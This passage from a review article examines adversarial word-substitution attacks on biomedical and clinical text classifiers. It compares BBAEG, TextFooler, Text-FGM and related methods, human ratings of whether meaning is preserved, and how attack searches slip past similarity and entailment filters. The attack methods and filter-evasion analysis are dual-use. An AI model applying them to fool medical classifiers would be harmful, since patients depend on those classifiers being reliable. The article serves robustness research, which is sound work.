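If no replacement changes the label, the attack tries misspellings. It scrambles two characters of a word or adds characters to its beginning or end. In Mondal's examples, "clozapine" becomes "clpazoine" and "schizophrenia" becomes "cdschizophrenia". If this fails too, the attack spells out numbers, so that "21-year-old" becomes "twenty-one-year-old" and "Covid19" becomes "Covid nineteen". If nothing changes the label, the attack keeps the version that lowers the probability of the correct label the most.

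Only BBAEG's replacing step is synonym substitution, and even in that step the words BERT predicts may not be synonyms. Misspelling words is a different kind of attack, and spelling out numbers tests whether the classifier treats two ways of writing a quantity alike. BBAEG lowered accuracy more than TextFooler and BAE did in most of Mondal's comparisons, but those results come from the full attack, so they don't show how much of the advantage came from medical synonyms.

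The order of the steps makes it harder to separate the effect of synonyms from that of other changes. Mondal's prose suggests that the attack tries synonyms on a text first and adds misspellings only if that fails. In the pseudocode, however, the attack tries every kind of change on one word before moving to the next. It could therefore misspell the most important word and return that text as a success before trying any synonyms for the second most important word. Measuring sensitivity to synonyms alone would require switching off the other changes, as Mondal did in a separate comparison.

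### Clozapine, clozapinum and hydrochloride

Mondal also shows how BAE changed the same sentence. The examples are handpicked, so they illustrate how the methods differ but not how often either one produces a good replacement.

| Original term | BAE's replacement | BBAEG's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| clozapine | hydrochloride | clozapinum |
| pulmonary eosinophilia | pulmonary disease | Loeffler Syndrome |

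"Hydrochloride" is part of many drug names, such as "metformin hydrochloride", but it doesn't identify a drug by itself, so it isn't a synonym for clozapine. BAE's sentence no longer identifies the medicine the patient received. If a classifier stopped reporting a drug side effect after this change, the new label wouldn't obviously be wrong, because important evidence had been removed.

When BBAEG replaces "clozapine" with its Latin name, "clozapinum", the text still refers to the same drug. But the word probably appears rarely, if ever, in the English text used to train a classifier. If the classifier fails on "clozapinum", the cause may be the unfamiliar spelling rather than an inability to connect two names for a drug. In that case, the test resembles a misspelling test, even though the replacement is a synonym. The brand name "Clozaril" would be more realistic in an American hospital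 note.

With the lung condition, BAE could replace only one of the two words, and its change from "eosinophilia" to "disease" made the diagnosis vaguer. BBAEG replaced the whole phrase with "Loeffler Syndrome", a term a doctor might write. Biomedical experts also rated BBAEG's texts as more natural than BAE's on average.

Loeffler syndrome is not an exact synonym for pulmonary eosinophilia. The National Library of Medicine's *Pulmonary Eosinophilia* (2025) lists it as an entry term for that condition, but Rush University's *Pulmonary Eosinophilia*, which shows the MeSH terms grouped by concept, places it under "Simple Pulmonary Eosinophilia", which MeSH marks as a narrower concept. UMLS also gives the two separate identifiers. The broader condition is C0034068 in CISMeF's *pulmonary eosinophilia*, an entry in a French catalogue of health terms, and Loeffler syndrome is C0242459 in *Simple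 pulmonary eosinophilia*, from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information.

The difference could matter to a doctor, because the altered sentence specifies a mild, temporary form of the condition and the original doesn't specify a form. NCBI's entry defines simple pulmonary eosinophilia as a transient disorder with a favourable prognosis. The broader term, pulmonary eosinophilia, also covers tropical eosinophilic pneumonia, which MeSH lists as a separate narrower concept.

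Mondal could have avoided this by accepting only terms from the same MeSH concept, but then the attack would have had almost no substitutes to try. The other terms in the main concept are "Pulmonary Eosinophilias", "Eosinophilia, Pulmonary" and "Eosinophilias, Pulmonary", which are plural or inverted forms of the same name. UMLS might supply a few more names from its other vocabularies, but a stricter definition of synonymy makes an attack look weaker, as any tighter constraint does.

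### Which synonyms a lookup can handle

Medical synonyms come about in several ways, and some are safer to replace automatically than others.

| Type of pair | Example | What a lookup provides | What needs context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and generic name | Ecotrin / aspirin | A link, though not always as a synonym | Whether the particular product matters |
| Clinical and lay term | cardiomegaly / enlarged heart | Both names under one concept | Mostly grammar and tone |
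| Abbreviation and full form | AF / atrial fibrillation | Both names under one concept | What the abbreviation means in this note |
| Current and obsolete name | schizophrenia / dementia praecox | Both names under one concept | Whether the old name fits the date and the patient |

Clinical and lay terms are the easiest pairs to look up. "Cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" belong to the same strict MeSH concept, so the attack can replace either with the other. It may also have to fix the grammar, as when "the patient has cardiomegaly" becomes "the patient has an enlarged heart." Going from lay to clinical language is harder when patients use their own words, because a vocabulary contains fixed phrases and "my heart is too big" may not match any of them.

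A brand name refers to a particular product, while a generic name refers to the drug in it. MeSH therefore places "Ecotrin" in a narrower concept than aspirin, but treats "acetylsalicylic acid" as a strict synonym. Replacing "Ecotrin" with "aspirin" preserves the drug but loses the product. The reverse replacement adds a detail missing from the note, since a patient on aspirin may be taking another brand or an unbranded tablet. A lookup can also miss a brand name. DrugBank's description of clozapine mentions Clozaril, but its synonym list doesn't include it, so an attack that reads only that list will never try it.

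Expanding an abbreviation is harder than introducing one. Once the attack has found "atrial fibrillation" in a note, it can get "AF" from UMLS without guessing what the original meant, though a reader may still have to work out the result because "AF" can also stand for "amniotic fluid". To replace "AF" with a full form, the attack must first determine which meaning is intended. The answer is probably obvious in a note from a heart clinic, but a program that looks up the letters without reading the rest of the note can't determine it. Mondal's case reports and tweets are a limited test of this problem, since hospital notes are typically much denser with abbreviations.

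Obsolete names are easy to find in medical vocabularies, but they can be poor substitutes. The National Library of Medicine lists "Dementia Praecox" in the same MeSH concept as "Schizophrenia", and BBAEG substitutes the older term for the newer one in another of Mondal's examples. *Dementia praecox*, an entry in the doctors' reference GPnotebook, credits the newer term to the Swiss psychiatrist Bleuler in 1908. A psychiatrist would probably recognise the older term, but another reader could mistake it for a form of dementia, and a doctor would have little reason to use it in a note today.

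Some old names no longer refer to a current diagnosis. The National Library of Medicine's *Schizophrenia, Childhood* (2026) warns indexers not to use "childhood schizophrenia" to mean schizophrenia in a child. The term belongs to an obsolete category for childhood disorders that doctors once considered a form of schizophrenia. MeSH now places that category under pervasive developmental disorders, a group that includes autism. An attack that treated "schizophrenia in a child" and "childhood schizophrenia" as synonyms because of their similar wording would change the child's diagnosis.

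## Does the altered note still mean the same to a clinician?

A changed label counts against a classifier only if the old label is still correct for the altered note. There is a good argument that in medicine it usually is. Two names for one concept refer to the same thing, so "the patient developed urticaria" is true whenever "the patient developed hives" is.

Clinical notes also contain redundant information. A discharge summary for a patient with atrial fibrillation may list the diagnosis, describe the irregular rhythm on the heart tracing and name the blood thinner the patient takes for it. If an attack changes the diagnosis to a clumsy phrase such as "atrium; fibrillation", a doctor can work out the meaning from the rest of the note. A classifier may rely on the exact words "atrial fibrillation", in which case the attack has exposed a real weakness.

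This argument works for true synonyms, but attacks also replace words with looser matches. Some facts appear only once in a note. If an attack changes the only mention of an operation's side, the reader cannot recover the original.

Whether a substitution is acceptable also depends on whether it must preserve the full meaning or only the label. In the earlier metformin example, replacing "nausea" with "vomiting" would leave the label "side effect present" correct, but the note would record a symptom the patient never had. A researcher testing a side-effect classifier might accept that change, but a doctor treating the patient could not. Human evaluations of these attacks have measured both label and meaning preservation, with very different results.

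### Two experts rate BBAEG's texts

Mondal asked two biomedical experts to rate texts altered by three attacks on a BERT classifier: TextFooler, BAE and BBAEG, which looks up drug and disease names in medical vocabularies. The experts rated 100 randomly chosen texts per attack from each of two datasets, one of tweets and one of sentences from case reports. They decided whether each text reported a drug side effect and scored how natural the text sounded from 1 to 5.

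| Attack | Labels judged correct, tweets | Labels judged correct, case reports | Naturalness, tweets | Naturalness, case reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.85 | 0.78 | 3.78 | 3.55 |
| BAE | 0.88 | 0.84 | 3.95 | 3.89 |
| BBAEG | 0.94 | 0.90 | 4.23 | 4.56 |

BBAEG did best on every measure, which fits the idea that a medical vocabulary supplies better substitutes than a general embedding does. But with 100 texts per attack, its six-point lead over BAE could be due to chance on either dataset alone. The experts also didn't rate unaltered texts. Experts sometimes disagree with a dataset's labels even when the text is unaltered, so the attack may not have caused all of the disagreements on 6% to 10% of BBAEG's texts.

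The ratings don't measure the effect of synonyms alone either, because BBAEG also misspells words and spells out numbers. The experts found texts with synonyms more natural than texts with misspellings, but Mondal gives no separate scores. An expert can probably still read "clpazoine" as clozapine, so misspellings may have lowered the naturalness score without much affecting the label score.

Mondal's account of the rating process is also unclear. It describes two experts and reports the average of two annotators' scores, but mentions 50 annotations for each sample, which two people could not have provided independently. The naturalness score combines similarity of meaning with grammar, so a score of 4.56 doesn't rule out a fluent sentence with a slightly different meaning.

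### Readers' verdicts depend on the question

Larger studies have used general text and ordinary readers. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about film and service reviews altered using nine attack methods. Readers correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered reviews as positive or negative, compared with 88.78% of the originals.

Readers correctly labelled only 55.4% of BAE's texts, which is little better than guessing, but 85.9% of TextFooler's, which was not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals. The TextFooler result roughly agrees with an evaluation by its designers, Jin and colleagues, in which human labels for the original and altered versions of short film reviews agreed 92% of the time.

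TextFooler looks worse when readers judge meaning instead of the label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each pair from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. In one text, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

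Morris and colleagues also warn against asking people how "similar" two texts are. Readers tend to give high similarity scores to texts that share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. By that standard, two operation notes that differed only in "left" and "right" would score highly.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers to judge one word replacement at a time. The crowdworkers saw a short fragment of text before and after the change, with the replaced word highlighted, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the meaning survived. Only 24% of replacements by TextFooler, 13% by PWWS, 7% by BERT-Attack and 3% by BAE scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

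| Study | What readers judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | The label of the whole text | 92% agreement with the original's label, on film reviews |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | The label of the whole text | 85.9% correct |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether all the changes together preserve meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one change preserves meaning | 24% of changes scored above 5 |

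Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole attacks preserve meaning. They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was valid. If v is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

P(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · vⁱ

With v = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to about 6% for two words and 1.4% for three. Across the four attacks, an estimated 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

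The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate therefore overstates the share of attacks that are valid, partly because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But good replacements could cluster in certain texts. If a quarter of texts received only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, a quarter of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

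The low estimate is compatible with the high label scores. A film review usually expresses its opinion several times, so a reader can still recognise a negative review after a few odd replacements. A clinical label may depend on a single phrase, such as "no evidence of metastasis". Film reviews are therefore a poor guide to how often a clinical label would stay correct after words are replaced.

Part of the trouble may come from the task itself, because fooling a classifier one word at a time seems to produce awkward text even when a person chooses the words. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes a study in which people wrote adversarial examples by replacing words, and other people compared the results with those of four automated attacks. Under similar constraints, the machines' texts were about as natural and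 grammatical as the humans', although the humans made fewer grammatical errors than most of the attacks.

### Few of the replacements are synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 4,140 news texts in which PWWS had replaced 26,600 words with words from WordNet to fool a BERT classifier. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the text, and 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense.

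In one example, a film review contains the sentence "I highly recommend it". "Commend" can replace "recommend" there, but "urge" doesn't fit because it matches a different sense of the word, as in recommending that someone stay at home.

Chiang and Lee also counted the synonyms among 30 candidate replacements from other sources. The counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses gave an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. WordNet recorded no relation between most of the other candidates and the original word. BERT's top 30 predictions for a hidden word contained, on average, almost as many antonyms (0.06) as synonyms in the right sense (0.08).

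These counts probably make the attacks look somewhat worse than they are. Chiang and Lee treated WordNet as the standard, used a program to choose each word's sense, and did not ask people to judge the candidates they could not classify with WordNet. Some of those candidates may be acceptable in context. The problem would be greater for medical text, because WordNet lacks many medical terms and the same method would reject correct drug and disease names.

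### Stricter limits remove most successes

An attack can discard bad candidate substitutions if its filters are strict enough, so Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose new limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between the old and new word and to 0.98 between the old and new text. They also added a grammar checker, LanguageTool, and rejected any change in which it found a new error.

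Readers' average scores for preserved meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 on the three review datasets, but the attack now rarely succeeded. The last two rows of the table below cover entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp service reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
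| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Some of these attacks still succeed, so the models do have some real weakness. In one case, BERT's classification of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed from negative to positive when "film" became "films".

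The fall in attack success may make the models look more robust than they are, because strict similarity limits also remove good replacements. Hauser and colleagues point out that crowdworkers accepted some replacements with similarity scores below Morris and colleagues' limits. Such limits could exclude medical synonyms more often than other synonyms. "Cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" mean the same thing, but an embedding trained on general English is unlikely to place them close together, so a limit of 0.9 could easily exclude the pair.

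The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the success rate on IMDB reviews rose from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing only the sentence-similarity limit raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. BBAEG has no word-similarity limit for drug and disease names.

Morris and colleagues also found that 38% of altered texts had new grammatical errors. This figure is often misreported. One later paper on clinical language models, for example, cites it as the share of texts that changed meaning.

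### Why sentence similarity misses clinical differences

A sentence encoder usually gives close vectors to two texts that share nearly all their words, even if the one word that differs reverses the meaning.

A simplified calculation shows the effect of length. Suppose every word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and the vector for a text is the sum of its word vectors. Replacing one word in a text of n different words then gives a cosine similarity of

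(n − 1) / n

The similarity is 0.93 for a 15-word sentence and 0.99 for a 100-word paragraph, so the paragraph would pass even the 0.98 limit. Real sentence encoders are more sophisticated, but they also place related words such as "left" and "right" near each other, which would raise the similarity further.

Chiang and Lee found the same weakness in the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler and BAE use. They replaced between one and ten words in news texts with synonyms, antonyms or random words. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even with common words chosen at random, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Many attacks set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

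Small words often carry the most important information in clinical notes. The first example below is from *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026), and the others are invented.

| What changes | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Patient has chest pain | Patient denies chest pain |
| Severity | Mild narrowing of the aortic valve | Severe narrowing of the aortic valve |
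| Timing | Previous seizures | Ongoing seizures |
| Side of the body | Mass in the left kidney | Mass in the right kidney |

How likely an attack is to make such changes depends on where it gets its candidate words. In Chiang and Lee's tests, word similarity in counter-fitted embeddings distinguished antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly. A masked language model provides no such protection, because "right" fits the sentence about the kidney as well as "left" does. An attack that relies on one may have only sentence similarity to check meaning, and sentence similarity is worst at detecting these changes.

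### Checking that each version implies the other

Alkaeed and colleagues replace the similarity score with a test of whether each text implies the other. They use natural language inference (NLI) models, which read two texts and estimate the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For an original text p and a rewording p′, a model accepts the rewording if

P(p entails p′) ≥ 0.85 and P(p′ entails p) ≥ 0.85

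and if the probability of a contradiction stays below a set limit in both directions.

The entailment test has to run in both directions because a specific text entails a vaguer one. A patient with Loeffler syndrome has pulmonary eosinophilia, but a patient with pulmonary eosinophilia may not have Loeffler syndrome. A two-way test should reject BBAEG's replacement of "pulmonary eosinophilia" with "Loeffler Syndrome", provided the NLI model encodes how the two conditions are related. Replacing "has chest pain" with "denies chest pain" should fail in both directions.

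Alkaeed and colleagues reworded medical questions to test 16 language models. They took 200 questions from two public datasets and had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each. It expanded abbreviations, swapped clinical and lay terms, reordered sentences and made six other kinds of change. They instructed it to preserve every clinical fact, including numbers, negation, timing and side of the body.

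Three NLI models then tested each version, and at least two had to accept it. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, judged the remaining versions, with instructions to reject any change to the diagnosis, medication, symptoms, findings or clinical context. A clinician reviewed the same versions without seeing the judges' decisions, then reviewed again those the judges had rejected.

| Step | Rewordings left |
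|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini writes ten versions of each question | 2,000 |
| At least two of three NLI models accept | 1,776 |
| Language-model judges reject 23 | 1,753 |
| Clinician reinstates 8 of the 23 | 1,761 |

The clinician rejected 15 of the 1,776 versions that had passed the NLI test, or 0.84%. That is a good result for ordinary rewordings, although it depends on one person's judgement and on exam-style questions, which are tidier than hospital notes. The clinician did not review the 224 versions that the NLI models rejected, so we don't know how many of those were sound. If the NLI models tended to reject unusual but correct wording, the final set would be easier for language models than the real variation in doctors' wording.

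The layers of checking are also less independent than they look. Alkaeed and colleagues chose the 0.85 threshold by comparing how many versions the two judges accepted at thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90, so the judges' later approval partly reflects how the threshold was chosen. Judging by their names, all three NLI models were trained on MNLI, so they may share weaknesses that come from that dataset. If they do, requiring two of them to agree gives less protection than it would with unrelated models.

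NLI models are also classifiers that an attack can fool. In tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded on 95.1% of MNLI pairs with its original limits and on 14.8% with stricter ones. Those attacks targeted a BERT model, not the three models in this filter, but they show that an entailment test can also depend on exact wording.

### A search finds the filter's mistakes

A filter that works on natural rewordings can fail on attacks because an attack searches for texts that change the classifier's label. Texts whose meaning has changed are more likely to change the label, since a good classifier should change its answer when the facts change. The few such texts that the filter wrongly lets through therefore make up a much larger share of the attack's successes than of all the candidates that passed.

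Suppose 10,000 candidates pass a filter with the 0.84% error rate that the clinician found, so 84 change the note's meaning and 9,916 preserve it. Suppose also that the classifier changes its label for 60% of the 84, which is usually the right response, and for 1% of the 9,916, which is always a mistake. The attack then has about 50 false successes and 99 real ones, so about a third of its apparent successes come from the 0.84% of candidates that changed the meaning.

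In general, let b be the share of passing candidates that change the meaning, r the rate at which the classifier changes its label for those candidates, and e the rate at which it does so for the faithful ones. The share of successes that are false is

b·r / [b·r + (1 − b)·e]

The share of false successes grows as the classifier improves. If e falls from 1% to 0.1%, the 10,000 candidates contain about 10 real successes and 50 false ones, so five in six successes are false. Someone who counted all of them as real would greatly underestimate how robust the classifier had become.

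Worse candidates have a similar effect. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to preserve the facts, but an attack often starts with words that merely appear in similar contexts. If 10% of the candidates that pass the filter change the meaning and e is 1%, there are 600 false successes and 90 real ones.

All of these rates except the 0.84% are invented, and the calculation assumes that the attack keeps every success. A real attack usually stops at the first success, or picks the most similar text if several candidates succeed at the same step. Picking the most similar text helps only if the similarity measure reflects meaning, which it often doesn't for the clinical changes above.

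There is also direct evidence that searches exploit weak filters. Hauser and colleagues found that all four attacks they studied tended to favour replacements with low word similarity. The stricter version of TextFooler had a different weakness. Its high similarity limits favoured other forms of the original word, and when Chiang and Lee read its output, they found that many replacements were ungrammatical forms that the grammar checker, LanguageTool, had failed to flag.

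Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors in each altered text. They recommend testing filters on the abnormal sentences that attacks produce, since a filter may behave differently on ordinary text.

The same caution applies to the 99% of rewordings that the clinician approved after the NLI test. That figure supports using the filter on natural rewordings, but for an attack, clinicians would need to check the altered texts that fooled the classifier. Mondal's two experts came closer to this because they rated the attacks' output, so their ratings reflect the selection of texts that change the label. However, it is uncertain how Mondal collected those ratings.

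## How often do clinical classifiers change their answer?

In published tests, word-replacement attacks turned between about 13% and almost 80% of a medical classifier's correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model, the kind of text and the attack. The tests date from 2020 and 2021 and covered encoder models and older networks. The figures include altered texts whose meaning changed, so they overstate how often the attacks exposed a real error. However, a more thorough search might have exposed other errors.

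### Tweets and single sentences

Mondal attacked six classifiers that decide whether a text mentions a drug side effect. Five are encoder models, including RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer and on more data, and SciBERT, which was trained only on scientific papers. The sixth, HAN, is an older type of network. The table gives each classifier's accuracy before and after two of the attacks.

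| Model | Tweets: before | TextFooler | BBAEG | Case reports: before | TextFooler | BBAEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SciBERT | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| BioBERT | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Clinical BERT | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

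On tweets, BBAEG made 57% of BioBERT's correct answers wrong and 30% of RoBERTa's. It needed to change 19% of the words to fool RoBERTa, compared with 13% for BioBERT. BioBERT's accuracy under attack was 0.37, which is worse than random guessing between two labels. Accuracy can fall this low because the attack searches each text separately for changes that make the classifier fail.

These figures come from the full BBAEG attack, which includes misspellings. Mondal also tested synonym replacement and letter scrambling separately on two of the encoders. Synonym replacement alone, with substitutes that still included words predicted by BERT, lowered accuracy by about 35 points on average, and letter scrambling alone lowered it by about 38.

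The texts are tweets and single sentences from published case reports, not clinical notes. The repetition in a discharge summary should make a classifier harder to fool, but the summary's length gives an attacker many more words to try replacing.

TextFooler was less effective on these medical texts than it usually is on general text. It made BERT get 37% of its previously correct answers wrong on tweets and 31% on case reports. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a comparison of defences on general text, the same attack cut an undefended encoder's accuracy on short film-review sentences from 91.5% to 6.6%, a success rate of 93%. Medical sentences may be harder for TextFooler because its general-English embeddings offer few substitutes for drug and disease names. BBAEG has such substitutes and lowered BERT's accuracy further, but accuracy stayed far above 6.6%. The studies may also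 have set different similarity limits.

### Discharge summaries

Wang and colleagues attacked Clinical BERT, a readmission classifier, on real discharge summaries. They report that their gradient-based attack, Text-FGM, succeeded almost 80% of the time when it could change up to 8% of the words.

That rate is hard to reconcile with the accuracies reported elsewhere in the same paper. The last column below is calculated from those accuracies.

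| Limit on words changed | Accuracy under Text-FGM | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.672 | – |
| 4% | 0.483 | 28% |
| 8% | 0.450 | 33% |
| 16% | 0.407 | 39% |

If the attack had made 80% of the correct answers wrong, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.13. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have measured accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked summaries, but this is a guess. With an 80% success rate, an equal mixture would give an accuracy of about 0.40, which is closer to their figure. It is safest to conclude that the attack changed between a third and four-fifths of the correct predictions.

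Nobody rated how well the altered summaries kept their meaning. Wang and colleagues print a few examples and call them indistinguishable to a human reader, but Text-FGM does not require replacements to be synonyms.

Mistakes are also harder to define when a model predicts readmission. The label records whether the patient came back to hospital, and rewording the summary can't change that. The label therefore stays correct even if the attack replaces a mild illness with a serious one, although a good model should then predict a higher risk. In contrast, a reader can check a side-effect label against the altered sentence.

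The readmission classifier was right only 67% of the time, so it probably made many of its predictions with little confidence, and a small change in wording can flip those. A more accurate model might be harder to fool, or might only seem harder to fool because fewer of its predictions are borderline.

Raja and Tuwani also used MIMIC-III discharge summaries, but their attack misspelled words in ways that left each word obvious to a human reader. Their coding model was a convolutional network, an older design. Before the attack, the share of its five highest-ranked codes that were correct was 0.62.

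| Words misspelled | Words chosen by gradient | Words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.549 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 0.462 | 0.574 |
| 30 | 0.377 | 0.567 |

The summaries averaged about 1,400 words, so 30 misspellings affect roughly 2% of the text. The score fell by 24 points when the attack used the gradient to choose which words to misspell, but by only 5 when it chose them at random. A successful attack is therefore weak evidence about how well the same model handles a doctor's accidental typos.

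These misspellings are especially damaging because the model replaces any word that appears fewer than three times in the training documents with a placeholder for "unknown". Changing "tracheostomy" to "tacheostomy" therefore almost certainly removes the word from the model's input, whereas a synonym would usually replace it with another word from the training documents.

### Four encoders on five tasks

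*Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) covers more tasks than any other study. It tests attacks on BioBERT, SciBERT, BioMed-RoBERTa (RoBERTa further trained on biomedical papers) and Bio-ClinicalBERT (BioBERT further trained on hospital notes).

Three of the five tasks use biomedical literature: identifying how a treatment relates to a disease, labelling the role of a sentence in an abstract, and answering research questions. In the other two, the model reads a pair of clinical sentences and either decides whether the first implies the second or scores how similar they are.

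Replacing whole words lowered the models' scores by 18.9 points on average, and altering characters lowered them by 21. The following word-level averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Word-level attack | Access to the model | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger, white-box version | Gradients | 19.8 |
| HotFlip | Gradients | 19.6 |
| TextBugger, black-box version | Outputs only | 18.3 |
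| TextFooler | Outputs only | 17.9 |

HotFlip uses gradients to estimate which swaps will raise the model's error most, and TextBugger replaces important words with their neighbours in an embedding space. Access to the model's internals gave an attacker less than two extra points on average, so hiding the model's parameters would have offered little protection in these tests.

TextFooler's effect ranged from 11.2 points, for Bio-ClinicalBERT on treatment relations, to 23.3 points, for BioMed-RoBERTa on sentences from abstracts. The averages need careful interpretation because the tasks use different measures. A point is one percentage point of accuracy on some tasks and 0.01 in the correlation coefficient on the similarity task.

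Moradi and Samwald adapted TextFooler to medicine by taking candidate replacements from an embedding trained on biomedical articles. This embedding offers more medical words but lacks the counter-fitting that keeps antonyms apart in TextFooler's original embedding. They checked the similarity of the whole text with a version of BioBERT, which may not detect a change in one clinical word.

Moradi and Samwald count one changed answer as a model failure, though it is arguably correct for the altered text. In the original example, the first sentence describes a heart tracing and a scan, and the second says that the patient has an "acute STEMI", a type of heart attack. The correct label is that the first sentence implies the second. The attack changed "acute" to "severe", among other replacements, and BioBERT changed its answer to "neutral". But "acute" describes how suddenly an illness begins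 and "severe" describes how bad it is, so a tracing could support one without supporting the other.

BioBERT made a clearer mistake on another example, a sentence from an abstract about the best strategy to "protect individuals" against meningococcal disease. The attack changed this to the best approach to "preserve people" against meningococcal illness, and BioBERT changed its label from "background" to "methods". The new sentence is clumsy, but it doesn't describe a method. Without ratings from clinicians, there is no way to tell how much of the 17.9 points comes from each kind of example.

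### Finding the names of drugs and diseases

Several studies tested entity recognition, in which a model marks the words in a text that name a drug or disease. This differs from giving a whole note one label, but hospitals could use it to prepare text for a classifier, and the experiments deal more directly with medical synonyms.

In 2020, Araujo and colleagues tested a BERT model with further training on biomedical abstracts. They swapped in UMLS names without searching for the most damaging ones. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it marked that were correct with the share of true names it found, fell from 0.90 to 0.74 for chemicals and from 0.84 to 0.36 for diseases.

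A follow-up, *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, 2021), tested more models on more collections. It reports relative drops, meaning the loss as a share of the original score. For chemicals, the 16-point fall from 0.90 to 0.74 is a relative drop of 18%. Across BioBERT, general BERT and another biomedical BERT, UMLS synonyms caused an average relative drop of 30.8%. The two papers are not fully independent, since one model's scores on the shared collection match to three decimal places.

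Araujo and colleagues think performance dropped more on disease names partly because the attack changed more of them and because the substitutes looked less like the originals. "Arrhythmia" became "heart conduction disorder", while "morphine" became "morphine sulfate". Neither is an exact synonym, and the first also turns one word into three. If a model finds only part of the new name, its answer probably isn't counted as correct.

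These are large drops for a test with no search, but they can't be converted into a rate of changed labels for clinical notes. In entity recognition, the model has to mark the very words that the test replaced, while a note classifier can often rely on the rest of the text. In the 2020 study, synonyms even improved performance on a task that scores the similarity of two sentences. The model's correlation with the human scores rose from 0.83 to 0.87, possibly because a new name in one sentence made it more like the other.

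Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij did search for damaging synonyms, adapting TextFooler to replace ordinary words around drug and disease names but not the names themselves. Their paper, *Breaking BERT*, is separate from the tweet sentiment study of the same name mentioned earlier. They tested about 500 sentences from each of two biomedical collections. The table shows how many names each model found in the original sentences but got completely wrong after the substitutions.

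| Model | Disease collection | Disease and chemical collection |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.2% | 38.8% |
| BioBERT | 20.9% | 37.9% |
| SciBERT | 26.4% | 45.0% |

The attack made another 29% to 53% of the names partly wrong. Replacing one word was often enough to cause an error, and on general text that word was usually within a word or two of the name. Human readers judged the grammar of the altered sentences worse than that of the originals but still acceptable. They did not rate meaning. Some of the listed synonyms had the wrong sense, such as "paddled" for "surfed" in a sentence about surfing the internet.

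The same paper reports a success rate above 99% on biomedical text for an attack that replaced a name with a different one of the same type, such as the anti-epileptic drug clonazepam with lorazepam. This is not synonym substitution, because the altered text describes a different medicine. A model should still mark lorazepam as a drug, so the failures are real, but they show that the models handle less familiar names poorly.

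### Recent tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have searched for synonym substitutions that make a classifier mislabel clinical notes. The closest recent work changes medical terms but doesn't search for the most damaging changes.

*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) studies an encoder that labels research articles by type, such as randomised trial or case report. The collection contains 166,192 articles from PubMed, a database of medical literature. The researchers used UMLS to replace 30%, 50% or all of the medical terms a program found in each text.

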